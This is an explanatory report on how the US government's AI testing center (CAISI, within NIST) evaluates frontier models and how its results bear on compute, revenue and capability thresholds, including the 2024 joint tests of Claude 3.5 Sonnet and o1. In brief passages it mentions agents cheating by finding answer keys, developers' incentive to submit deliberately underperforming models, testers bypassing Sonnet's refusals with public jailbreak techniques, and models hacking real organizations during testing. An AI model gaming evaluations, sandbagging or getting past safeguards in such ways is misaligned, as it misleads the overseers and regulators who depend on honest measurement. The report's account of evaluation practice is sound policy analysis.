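# US government tests of frontier AI models (CAISI and NIST) as evidence for legal thresholds

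## What the center is and what a legal threshold needs from its tests

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. The center concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Its staff give a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or answering a question about a dangerous pathogen, and compare its results with those of other models. A law covering every AI system would include spam filters and chess programs, so lawmakers set a legal threshold that decides which models or developers the law covers. Government measurements of what models can do are an obvious source of evidence for where to set that threshold.

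NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's duties. The center is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries, looks for backdoors in them, and works on test methods with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

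The center has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The present name, CAISSI, follows the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, and had appeared in the press by 12 October. The order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, it did not change the statutory definition of AI, so a statute that applies to "artificial intelligence" still covers the same systems.

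The center has never had the power, under any of its names, to compel a test. A developer that declines to sign an agreement breaks no law, and one that signs may release its model whatever the testers find. In May 2025 Lutnick said that the government would check models but "we're not going to regulate it", in remarks reprinted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the center lacked permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the draft bills to provide it. The center can test a model without asking anyone only if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

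The center is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Even so, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

### How an evaluation works

Suppose testers want to know how well a model with access to a web browser can book flights. They start with a task set of, say, 50 booking requests, some easy and some hard, each with a mock airline site and a correct result written down in advance. The tasks stand in for every booking a real customer might want, and if they don't resemble real bookings, no later step will fix that. Once the tasks are on the internet, a model may have trained on them, and a high score may reflect memorization. Testers therefore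 keep some tests held-out, which means they never publish the tasks.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. With a bare instruction and a single attempt, the model might complete 20 of the 50 bookings. With a better prompt, a calendar tool and a chance to check its own work, it might complete 31. Repeated attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This matters little to an airline customer, but someone attacking a computer network can usually try again. A low score after light elicitation is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability.

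Safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitors that keep a model from giving harmful help, interfere with tests of dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero even if it could have written it. Edwards reported that developers therefore often give the center versions with reduced or no safeguards. Scores from these versions measure the model's underlying ability, which ordinary customers may never encounter.

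Checking only the end state is the simplest way to score an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own), but it can miss serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave AP the example of booking a flight. An agent can book the right flight on the right day and still have made "a huge mistake" on the way, which only someone who read the whole sequence of steps would know. For instance, it might have bought and abandoned two wrong tickets first. Agents also sometimes get credit for tasks they solved by finding the answer key. The center's research blog has a post about cheating in agent evaluations.

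The last step is to compare models, because a score of 31 out of 50 means little until another model has attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. Suppose a reference model completes 27, so the scores are 62 and 54 percent. If the tasks count as random draws from a larger class, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is about 7 percentage points for each model and nearly 10 for the difference between them, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. Testers can reduce the error somewhat by comparing the models task by task. The assumption of random draws is itself open to question, and in AI 800-3 NIST urges evaluators to explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyze their results.

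For some risks, such as a chatbot helping a novice make a pathogen, the useful comparison is between novices with the chatbot and novices without it, rather than between two models. The difference between the two groups is called uplift. Measuring it is expensive because it takes human participants, and the method is unsettled. The center asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026.

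### Three kinds of threshold and their evidence

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware. How much an evaluation can help depends on the kind of threshold the law sets.

The most familiar legal threshold is based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 10^26 is a common figure in American rules. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, without any testing. But compute is a proxy for dangerous capability, and the case for 10^26 rests on the belief that models above it can do dangerous things that models below it cannot. Checking that belief requires models on both sides of the threshold, with known training compute and scores on the same tasks under the same elicitation. One can then count the harmless models that the threshold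 catches and the dangerous ones that it misses.

Moving a compute threshold takes evidence that the relation between training compute and capability has shifted. There is good reason to expect such shifts, since developers keep learning to get more from the same compute. Suppose the compute needed for some hacking skill falls by two thirds each year. After two years, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations has the skill that once took 10^26, and a threshold left at 10^26 misses it. A test of one model cannot detect this change, but a series of tests might if the training compute of each model is also known. Many developers do not publish that figure, and it cannot be learned by testing the finished model.

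A revenue threshold sorts developers by annual income. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets one at $500 million, alongside a compute threshold. The main reason for such a threshold is that large companies can afford reports and audits that would be too expensive for small ones. The relevant evidence is therefore mostly financial, and the center has nothing to add on compliance costs. Its tests bear on a different assumption, that companies below the threshold do not make models as dangerous as those of companies above it. If the center found that a small developer's open-weight model came close to the leading American models on cyber tasks, that would cast doubt on the assumption. The center is well placed to collect this evidence because it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

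A capability threshold covers a model based on what it can do, without using proxies. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets a classified threshold of this kind for cyber capabilities. Because the test is part of the rule, the rule has to fix everything that was left open in the flight example: the tasks, the amount of elicitation, the scoring and the passing mark. The 95 percent interval around a score of 31 out of 50 runs from about 49 to 75 percent, so with a passing mark of 60 percent, that model's legal status would depend largely on chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points either way would take about 1,000 tasks. The rule's drafters would also need evidence, such as uplift studies, that the score tracks real-world harm.

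A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold has a reason to submit a model that performs badly, so testers can no longer assume that every developer wants the best score. A model's capabilities are also known only after someone tests it, so where testing is voluntary, a developer could avoid the threshold by declining the test. One solution is to use compute to determine who must submit to testing and test results to determine who is covered, but that requires a legal duty to submit, which the center's agreements do not create.

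### Independent of whom

Slides that NIST (2025) prepared when the center was first renamed show it continuing to operate within NIST, so AP's description of it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department" overstates its organizational independence. The center may still be independent in other ways, but these need to be specified, because a test can be independent of one party and quite dependent on another.

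An independent test usually means one that is independent of the developer. The center is funded from the federal budget, and its own staff can design tasks and write up the results. For an unreleased model, however, the testers depend on the developer for the version they test, the documents they see and the time they have. Private evaluation firms have the same weakness, and AI companies can limit their access or not use them at all, as AP pointed out. The center is more financially independent than those firms, but its access to models is not obviously better.

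Independence from political leadership means that no elected official or appointee decides which models to test, or which results to release, for reasons unrelated to the measurement. Reports from autumn 2026 raise doubts about this independence, though they rest on unnamed sources. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, AP cited two former government officials who described a request that the center's staff report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring the center prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen. The two kinds of independence can also conflict, as an episode earlier in the year showed. White House officials were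 reportedly concerned about a new director, Collin Burns, because of his ties to his former employer, Anthropic. He was out of the job after four days, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take it.

The tester should also be independent of whoever sets the threshold, because a tester who also sets the threshold can pick tasks that put it where they want. The center's independence therefore varies with who sets the threshold. It is an outsider to the California and New York legislatures and has no say in their bills. For a threshold in an executive order, the same president directs both the center and the officials who set it. With foreign laws, the center is close to being an interested party, since its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

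This last kind of independence, between tester and rule-maker, is not essential. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both crash-tests cars and sets their safety standards. But it publishes its crash data, so an outsider who thinks a standard is wrong can use the data to argue against it. Publishing results makes up for much of the missing independence, so who was in charge matters much more when results stay secret.

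### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every case in which the center's tests were relevant to a legal threshold, or could have been, though the cases differ in almost every detail.

1. Who chose the model? If developers volunteer their models, the sample contains what developers were content to have tested. A collection made up only of the largest companies' newest systems is little help with a compute threshold, because it has nothing from below the line.

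2. What access did the testers have? They may have used the public version as any customer would, or a version without safeguards, or the model's parameters themselves. The length of access counts too, since elicitation takes time.

3. What was measured? Raw capability, the strength of safeguards and uplift to a human user are different quantities, and a threshold written in terms of one of them gets little support from a measurement of another.

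4. Who outside can check the result? A full report with sample tasks allows a good deal of checking, and a sentence in a developer's system card (the document that a developer publishes about a new model) allows almost none. Held-out tests make this harder for honest reasons, because the secrecy that protects the questions from training also keeps out critics. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports at all.

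5. Could the result move a legal threshold? For that there has to be a threshold of the right kind, an official or legislature with authority to change it, and a finding that bears on whether the line should be higher or lower. A careful test of a dangerous model can fail on all of these counts if no law in force refers to anything that the test measured.

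## The 2023 reporting threshold that the Commerce Department was told to update

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. It set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for keeping it up to date. The center was in the same department, so its test results could easily reach the Secretary, who could change the threshold.

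### A capability definition with a compute trigger

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, which perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still met the definition, so someone applying it would want to test a version without safeguards, which developers now often give the center.

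Section 4.2 of the order presumably used compute as the trigger because companies also had to report planned training, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins). Section 4.2 gives no reason for either number. The lower one probably reflects a belief that a specialized biological model needs far less training than a chatbot to become dangerous. If so, the order already treated the right compute threshold as dependent on the training data.

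Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in about 11.6 days.

All of these numbers were temporary. The Secretary of Commerce was to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order gave the Secretary 90 days to start the reporting but no deadline for defining the conditions, so 10^26 would apply until the Secretary replaced it. A separate passage on foreign customers of American cloud companies required the Secretary to determine which models could help with cyberattacks, and it also used 10^26 in the meantime.

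The order also told NIST to create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and write guidance for red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers were to report their results on those tests. But neither the benchmarks nor the test results appear in the passage on updating the threshold, so the Secretary was free to use them but not required to.

### The proposed reporting rule of 2024

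The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS started on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions.

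BIS kept the order's 10^26 threshold for models but changed some of the technical conditions. It raised the networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but gave no technical reason in the notice for that change. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center and moved biological models to a separate survey. Finally, it specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, since a developer counting the pair as one would report half as much compute.

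The only evidence that BIS cited on the number is *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an April 2024 page by the research group Epoch AI. A footnote cites it to support the statement that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". That statement comes in the part of the notice on small businesses, where BIS had to show that the rule would not burden them. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. This is good evidence that the rule would cost companies little, but not that models above 10^26 are dangerous or that those below are safe. The same evidence would have supported a threshold of 10^27 even more strongly.

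BIS expected to update the threshold and observed that this might limit the number of additional companies covered as the industry grew, so it had a higher threshold in mind. But a threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to come down as training becomes more efficient. The notice does not discuss this conflict. Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

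The rule might have produced some of the missing evidence, since BIS would have learned about large training runs and those models' red-team results. But the tests would have been the developers' own, and the Defense Production Act, the law under which BIS was acting, generally keeps such reports confidential. A bigger problem was that only companies above one of the thresholds had to report, so a dangerous model trained by a smaller company with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally never have appeared in the data. The reports could have given a reason to raise the 10^26 threshold, by showing that models just above it were harmless, but they could hardly have shown that it should be lowered.

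President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had taken comments until October 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The duty to define and update the conditions ended with the order. The Defense Production Act still lets a president require information from companies for studies of the defense industry, so a later administration could probably bring back the reports without new legislation. By the time Trump revoked the order, the 10^26 threshold was well known, and state legislators reused it in their bills.

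### The export rule on model weights

One week before the revocation, BIS had put a second rule into effect, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Much of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on model weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. As published, the rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of any model trained on more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination. BIS would normally refuse the license, but companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories could use an exception if they met security conditions. BIS was strict because weights are easy to copy and, once stolen, would be hard to stop from spreading.

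BIS explained its choice of measure in much more detail here than in the 2024 notice. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and cited published research showing that, for a fixed model architecture, more compute is associated with better performance. It also acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and promised to consider them.

BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. The first was that models below that number were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing. This argument is about enforcement and holds however dangerous those models are. BIS wrote that they had already shown "concerning capabilities". The second reason was that technical experts from across the government agreed that the next generation of models, those trained on 10^26 operations, would make it significantly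 easier to threaten national security. That is a forecast about capabilities, the kind of claim the center's tests can check. BIS named neither the experts nor any test, so a reader of the rule cannot tell whether the experts included the center's staff.

The effective threshold was also supposed to rise without a new rule as open-weight models improved. BIS left open-weight models uncontrolled, and none was then known to have passed 10^26. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above 10^26. Controlling a closed model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one.

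How fast the threshold would rise depends on the meaning of "powerful". If it means compute, a closed model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 operations would stay controlled until someone released an open-weight model trained on more. If it means performance on tests, an open-weight model trained on 6 × 10^25 operations could end that control by scoring higher. The second meaning would have required regular comparisons of open and closed models on the same tasks, and the center was an obvious body to make them. Its later tests of Chinese models included similar comparisons.

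On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew that final rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect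 until the department completed a rescission. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the export regulations still contained the category for controlled model weights on 7 August 2026, so a federal compute threshold remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

### From a test score to a compute number

No known federal document cites an evaluation by the center as a reason to keep or change the 10^26 threshold. The order predates the center's first tests. The 2024 proposal relied on a count of models, and BIS explained the number in the export rule by citing the unnamed experts and research about compute. By January 2025 the center had published joint tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so there was some evidence to cite, though not much. Even with more results, BIS would have had trouble deriving a compute threshold from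 them.

Suppose officials decide that a model is dangerous once it solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. They test three models from one developer, trained on 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, which score 30, 52 and 70 percent. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for compute, puts the 60 percent mark at about 1.6 × 10^26. If a second developer has better training methods, and its models score ten points higher at each level of compute, the same calculation gives about 9 × 10^25. Both answers are correct, but only for one developer in one year. BIS's "fixed model architecture" condition hides this difficulty, because a legal threshold has to cover developers whose architectures and methods differ, and keep covering them as the methods change.

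For the first developer, a measurement error of 7 points, the standard error on a 50-task test, would also move the estimated threshold by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. More tasks would shrink that error, but the threshold would still depend on the passing mark, which is a judgment about how much hacking skill is too much. Differences in elicitation could also lead two teams testing the same model to recommend different thresholds.

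The calculation also assumes that officials know each model's training compute. Executive Order 14409 later avoided the conversion by basing its threshold on cyber capabilities.

Tests are better at showing that a compute threshold is in the wrong place than at choosing a new one. If the center had found in 2024 that a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations did as well on held-out biology and cyber tasks as models trained on more than 10^26, that would have been a strong reason to think the order's threshold was missing models that fit its own definition. The Secretary would still have had to choose between lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25, which would also have covered many harmless models, and adding a capability test for models in between. That choice would have required evidence on how many models were in the gap and how much it would cost to report on them. Epoch AI's count of large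 models would have been useful here, as well as for estimating the burden on small businesses.

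## The 2024 joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two test reports that the center had published by January 2025 are still its fullest public accounts of testing American models before release. In August 2024 the center, then called US AISI, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on risks, according to ANSI's summary, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The center has since renegotiated them.

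US AISI ran both tests with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The developers saw the findings before releasing the models, but the public saw them on 19 November and 18 December, after the models had gone on sale. The November results were the first that the two institutes had shared from parallel tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

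Both models are now old. When o1 came out, it ranked first among the 86 models that Epoch AI tracked, and Epoch AI's *o1* page now ranks it 117th of 240. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, o1 scored 8 percent, and the best model now scores 55 percent. The change in hacking ability is harder to quantify. In 2024 none of the models solved any of the public hacking puzzles that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that their models had hacked into real organizations during routine pre-release testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

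### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Sonnet's abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tasks. They compared Sonnet with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though they did not run every model on every test.

In most of the tests, the model ran as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task and a record of its steps so far, the model proposed a command, and the software ran the command in an isolated environment and returned the output. This continued until the model finished or ran out of messages. Beforehand, staff tried the agent on practice tasks and fixed errors in the set-up. They tuned it mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, to reduce the chance of missing a large jump in dangerous ability. A small lead for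 Sonnet over an OpenAI model is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet is more capable.

For biology, US AISI gave Sonnet 1,166 questions in five categories from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It let the model use programming tools for the questions on cloning and on DNA and protein sequences. Sonnet did significantly worse than PhD-level experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading figures, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on sequences. Without the tools, it did worse than the experts on sequences too. US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

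The cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Sonnet solved 32.5 percent and the best reference model solved 35 percent, a difference of one challenge. The average success rate on a single attempt was 26.5 percent for Sonnet, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, and 25.8 percent for o1-preview.

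UK AISI had 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed and unpublished. Its experts rated each by the human skill required. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90 percent of the 29 challenges at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security training, and the June version solved 82 percent. At the next level, an apprentice with one to three years in the profession, the upgraded model solved five of 14 challenges (36 percent) and the June version solved four (29 percent). UK AISI also had people give hints on challenges that the model had failed. On one of the hardest, Sonnet consistently found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the crucial one even with help.

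US AISI tested AI development with nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. A score of zero means no improvement on the starting point, and 100 percent matches the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57 percent, with a standard error of 7 points, and the June version averaged 46 percent, with a standard error of 5. US AISI did not consider the gap statistically significant. In UK AISI's own tasks, Sonnet scored 66 percent on software engineering, compared with 64 for the June version, and 47 percent on general reasoning, compared with 35 for GPT-4o.

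In the safeguards test, both institutes got around the model's refusals in most cases with publicly known techniques, as researchers had already done with other models.

### The test of o1

For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used largely the same task sets and added the upgraded Sonnet to the reference models, but did not test safeguards. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

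The table gives the main scores from the two reports as percentages, with one standard error where the institutes published it. On Cybench and the UK cyber challenges, each model had ten attempts at each task.

| Task set | Sonnet, November | Best reference, November | o1, December | Best reference, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 ± 8 | 35 ± 8 |
| Cyber, non-expert level (UK) | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
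| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57 ± 7 | 46 ± 5 | 48 ± 4 | 49 ± 7 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The clearest sign of a new ability was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 challenges and the best reference models solved 14. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The gap in totals is less than one standard error of the difference, but a task-by-task comparison is more informative. o1 and each runner-up differed on four challenges, and o1 alone solved all four. If the two models were equally able, this would happen about one time in 16, so the evidence for a real difference is moderate. o1 was also still solving new challenges near the end of its 100-message limit, when the other models had leveled off, so a higher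 limit would probably have raised its score.

In biology, o1 with tools scored below human experts on sequences, cloning, protocols and figures and about level with them on tables. When US AISI asked each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took the most frequent answer, o1 matched the experts. US AISI didn't do the same for the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had gotten some of the multiple-choice questions right by elimination. But some of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as a DNA fragment length of 380 instead of 379. So the same model could look better or worse depending on a choice that a testing team could reasonably make either way.

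NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how other agencies helped with this test. Biology experts came from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the Cybench challenges were and what the models might manage in real operations. The institutes did not publish those opinions, which might have been more useful than the scores for setting a legal threshold because they concerned how the ability to solve puzzles could translate into harm.

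### The same model a month later

US AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet again in December, as a reference model for o1, so the same model has two sets of scores on the same public tasks. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5 to 35 percent, a difference of one challenge, and its MLAgentBench score fell from 57 to 49 percent.

The December text describes nine MLAgentBench tasks, but its results table lists only eight, leaving out the one on predicting house prices. That omission doesn't explain the fall, because scores also fell on the eight tasks that appear in both tables, from 58 to 49 percent for the upgraded Sonnet, from 44 to 30 for the June version and from 31 to 24 for GPT-4o. US AISI gave no reason, but it had raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and added a two-hour limit on tool running time. In November the June version's attempts had averaged 89 minutes of tool time, so the new limit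 probably cut some of its December attempts short.

The institutes had warned that their error bars did not cover changes in the design of the agent, and such a change can move a model across a legal threshold. If a law had covered any model scoring above 50 percent on these tasks, Sonnet would have been covered in November and exempt in December, though Anthropic had not changed the model. A capability threshold would therefore need a fixed message limit, time limit and agent software, and officials would need to rerun older models each time the set-up changed.

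### No verdict on safety

Both reports open with a disclaimer that the results should not be taken as a sign of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called the findings preliminary and partial, and asked readers not to treat the comparisons between models as reliable measures of relative capability. This last warning seems too strong for the Cybench results, where every model had the same tasks and number of attempts, but it is fair for the smaller gaps between models.

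The two institutes had good reasons for caution. They used one basic agent design and spent far less on each task than a human would have cost for the same work. Few of the UK cyber challenges required the skill of an experienced professional, and none required the skill of a government hacking team. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time it had. US AISI was uncertain how o1's biology scores translated into real-world risk, because it had no laboratory studies of uplift.

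Neither report mentions a legal threshold or the developers' own thresholds, although the 10^26 threshold of Executive Order 14110 was in force throughout. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) described the joint testing as a way to ensure that the model met ASL-2, one of the risk levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but nothing in the institutes' account supports that. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also went further than the testers. It described the biology and safeguards results as alarming and emphasized how well Sonnet did with biology tools. In the same tests, Sonnet scored well below the experts on cloning and protocols, which are at least as relevant to making a pathogen.

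The developers drew no public conclusions from the tests either. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing alongside a separate assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI stated in its o1 system card that the institutes had tested a version of the model and that their evaluations were not included. Developers do sometimes connect scores to their own thresholds. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, partly because it scored below a stronger model on every automated test. Anthropic both set that threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it. An independent tester could check such a decision only if it measured the same thing and was willing to state a conclusion.

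### The two tests as evidence for a threshold

All five models the institutes tested, including the reference models, came from Anthropic or OpenAI, the companies that had signed agreements. None was open-weight or from a small developer. The reports also give no training compute for any of the models, so nobody could use the scores to plot capability against compute, even roughly. Running a few older and smaller models with known compute on the public task sets would have taken little extra work and made the results much more useful to BIS, which was then considering comments on its proposed reporting rule.

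Access is the weakest part of the evidence. The institutes say only that they had "a limited period" with each model, without giving the number of days. Later tests suggest that it may have been short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists about a week for METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and seven days before launch for UK AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had longer with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at two weeks. Without the number of days, a reader can't judge whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or too little time to test it.

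The institutes mostly measured raw capability, along with the strength of Sonnet's safeguards. They did not measure uplift to human users, except in the few cases where a UK tester helped the model with a hacking challenge. The executive order's definition of a dangerous model covered help with weapons, which multiple-choice questions about ordinary biology do not directly test. The cyber tests were closer to the definition, which also covered automated hacking.

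The two reports are strongest in how much they let outsiders check. They name the exact model versions and describe the agents, the limits and the changes to each public benchmark. For Cybench, they list every challenge with each model's success rate and the fastest human team's time. A research group with enough money could have run LAB-Bench and Cybench on the released models and compared its results. Readers can also find minor errors in the published numbers. The o1 report's cyber summary gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46 percent, while the detailed results and NIST's web page give 36 percent. The detailed results also specify 13 challenges, which makes 36 percent impossible, since solving four would give 31 percent and solving five would give 38. Outsiders could not check the UK's private challenges or its biology findings in the same way.

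The Secretary of Commerce could still update the 10^26 threshold, and these results might have led to a change. The tested models were probably below the threshold, like nearly all models at the time, so clearly dangerous results from one of them would have been an argument for lowering it. But modest scores from a short test could not show that models below 10^26 were harmless or that the threshold was low enough.

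To argue for a lower threshold, officials would also have needed a stated danger level. UK AISI's skill ratings came closest to providing one. For example, a rule could have covered any model that solved half of the challenges meant for practitioners with three to ten years of experience. But only about four of the 47 challenges were at that level or above, so a single success would have moved the score by about 25 points. UK AISI also attached no consequence to any level. President Trump revoked the executive order 33 days after the o1 results came out, before the center had published tests of any other American model that might have filled these gaps.

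## The published tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

After the two joint tests of 2024, the center's public reports mainly covered models it could obtain by itself. In June 2026, NIST's list of the center's publications included evaluations of Chinese models, but its only reports devoted to American models were still those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

This is largely because leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so the center needs no agreement to test them. To evaluate GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the center's staff downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai could not limit the testers' time, see their questions or ask them to keep the results confidential. An American company that lends the center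 an unreleased model has more say over these conditions. Another reason is that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

The center runs American models on the same tasks for comparison, so its reports on Chinese models are the main public source of its scores for American models released after 2024.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 in 2025

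On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1. The American reference models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

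The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Another comparison found that one of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average.

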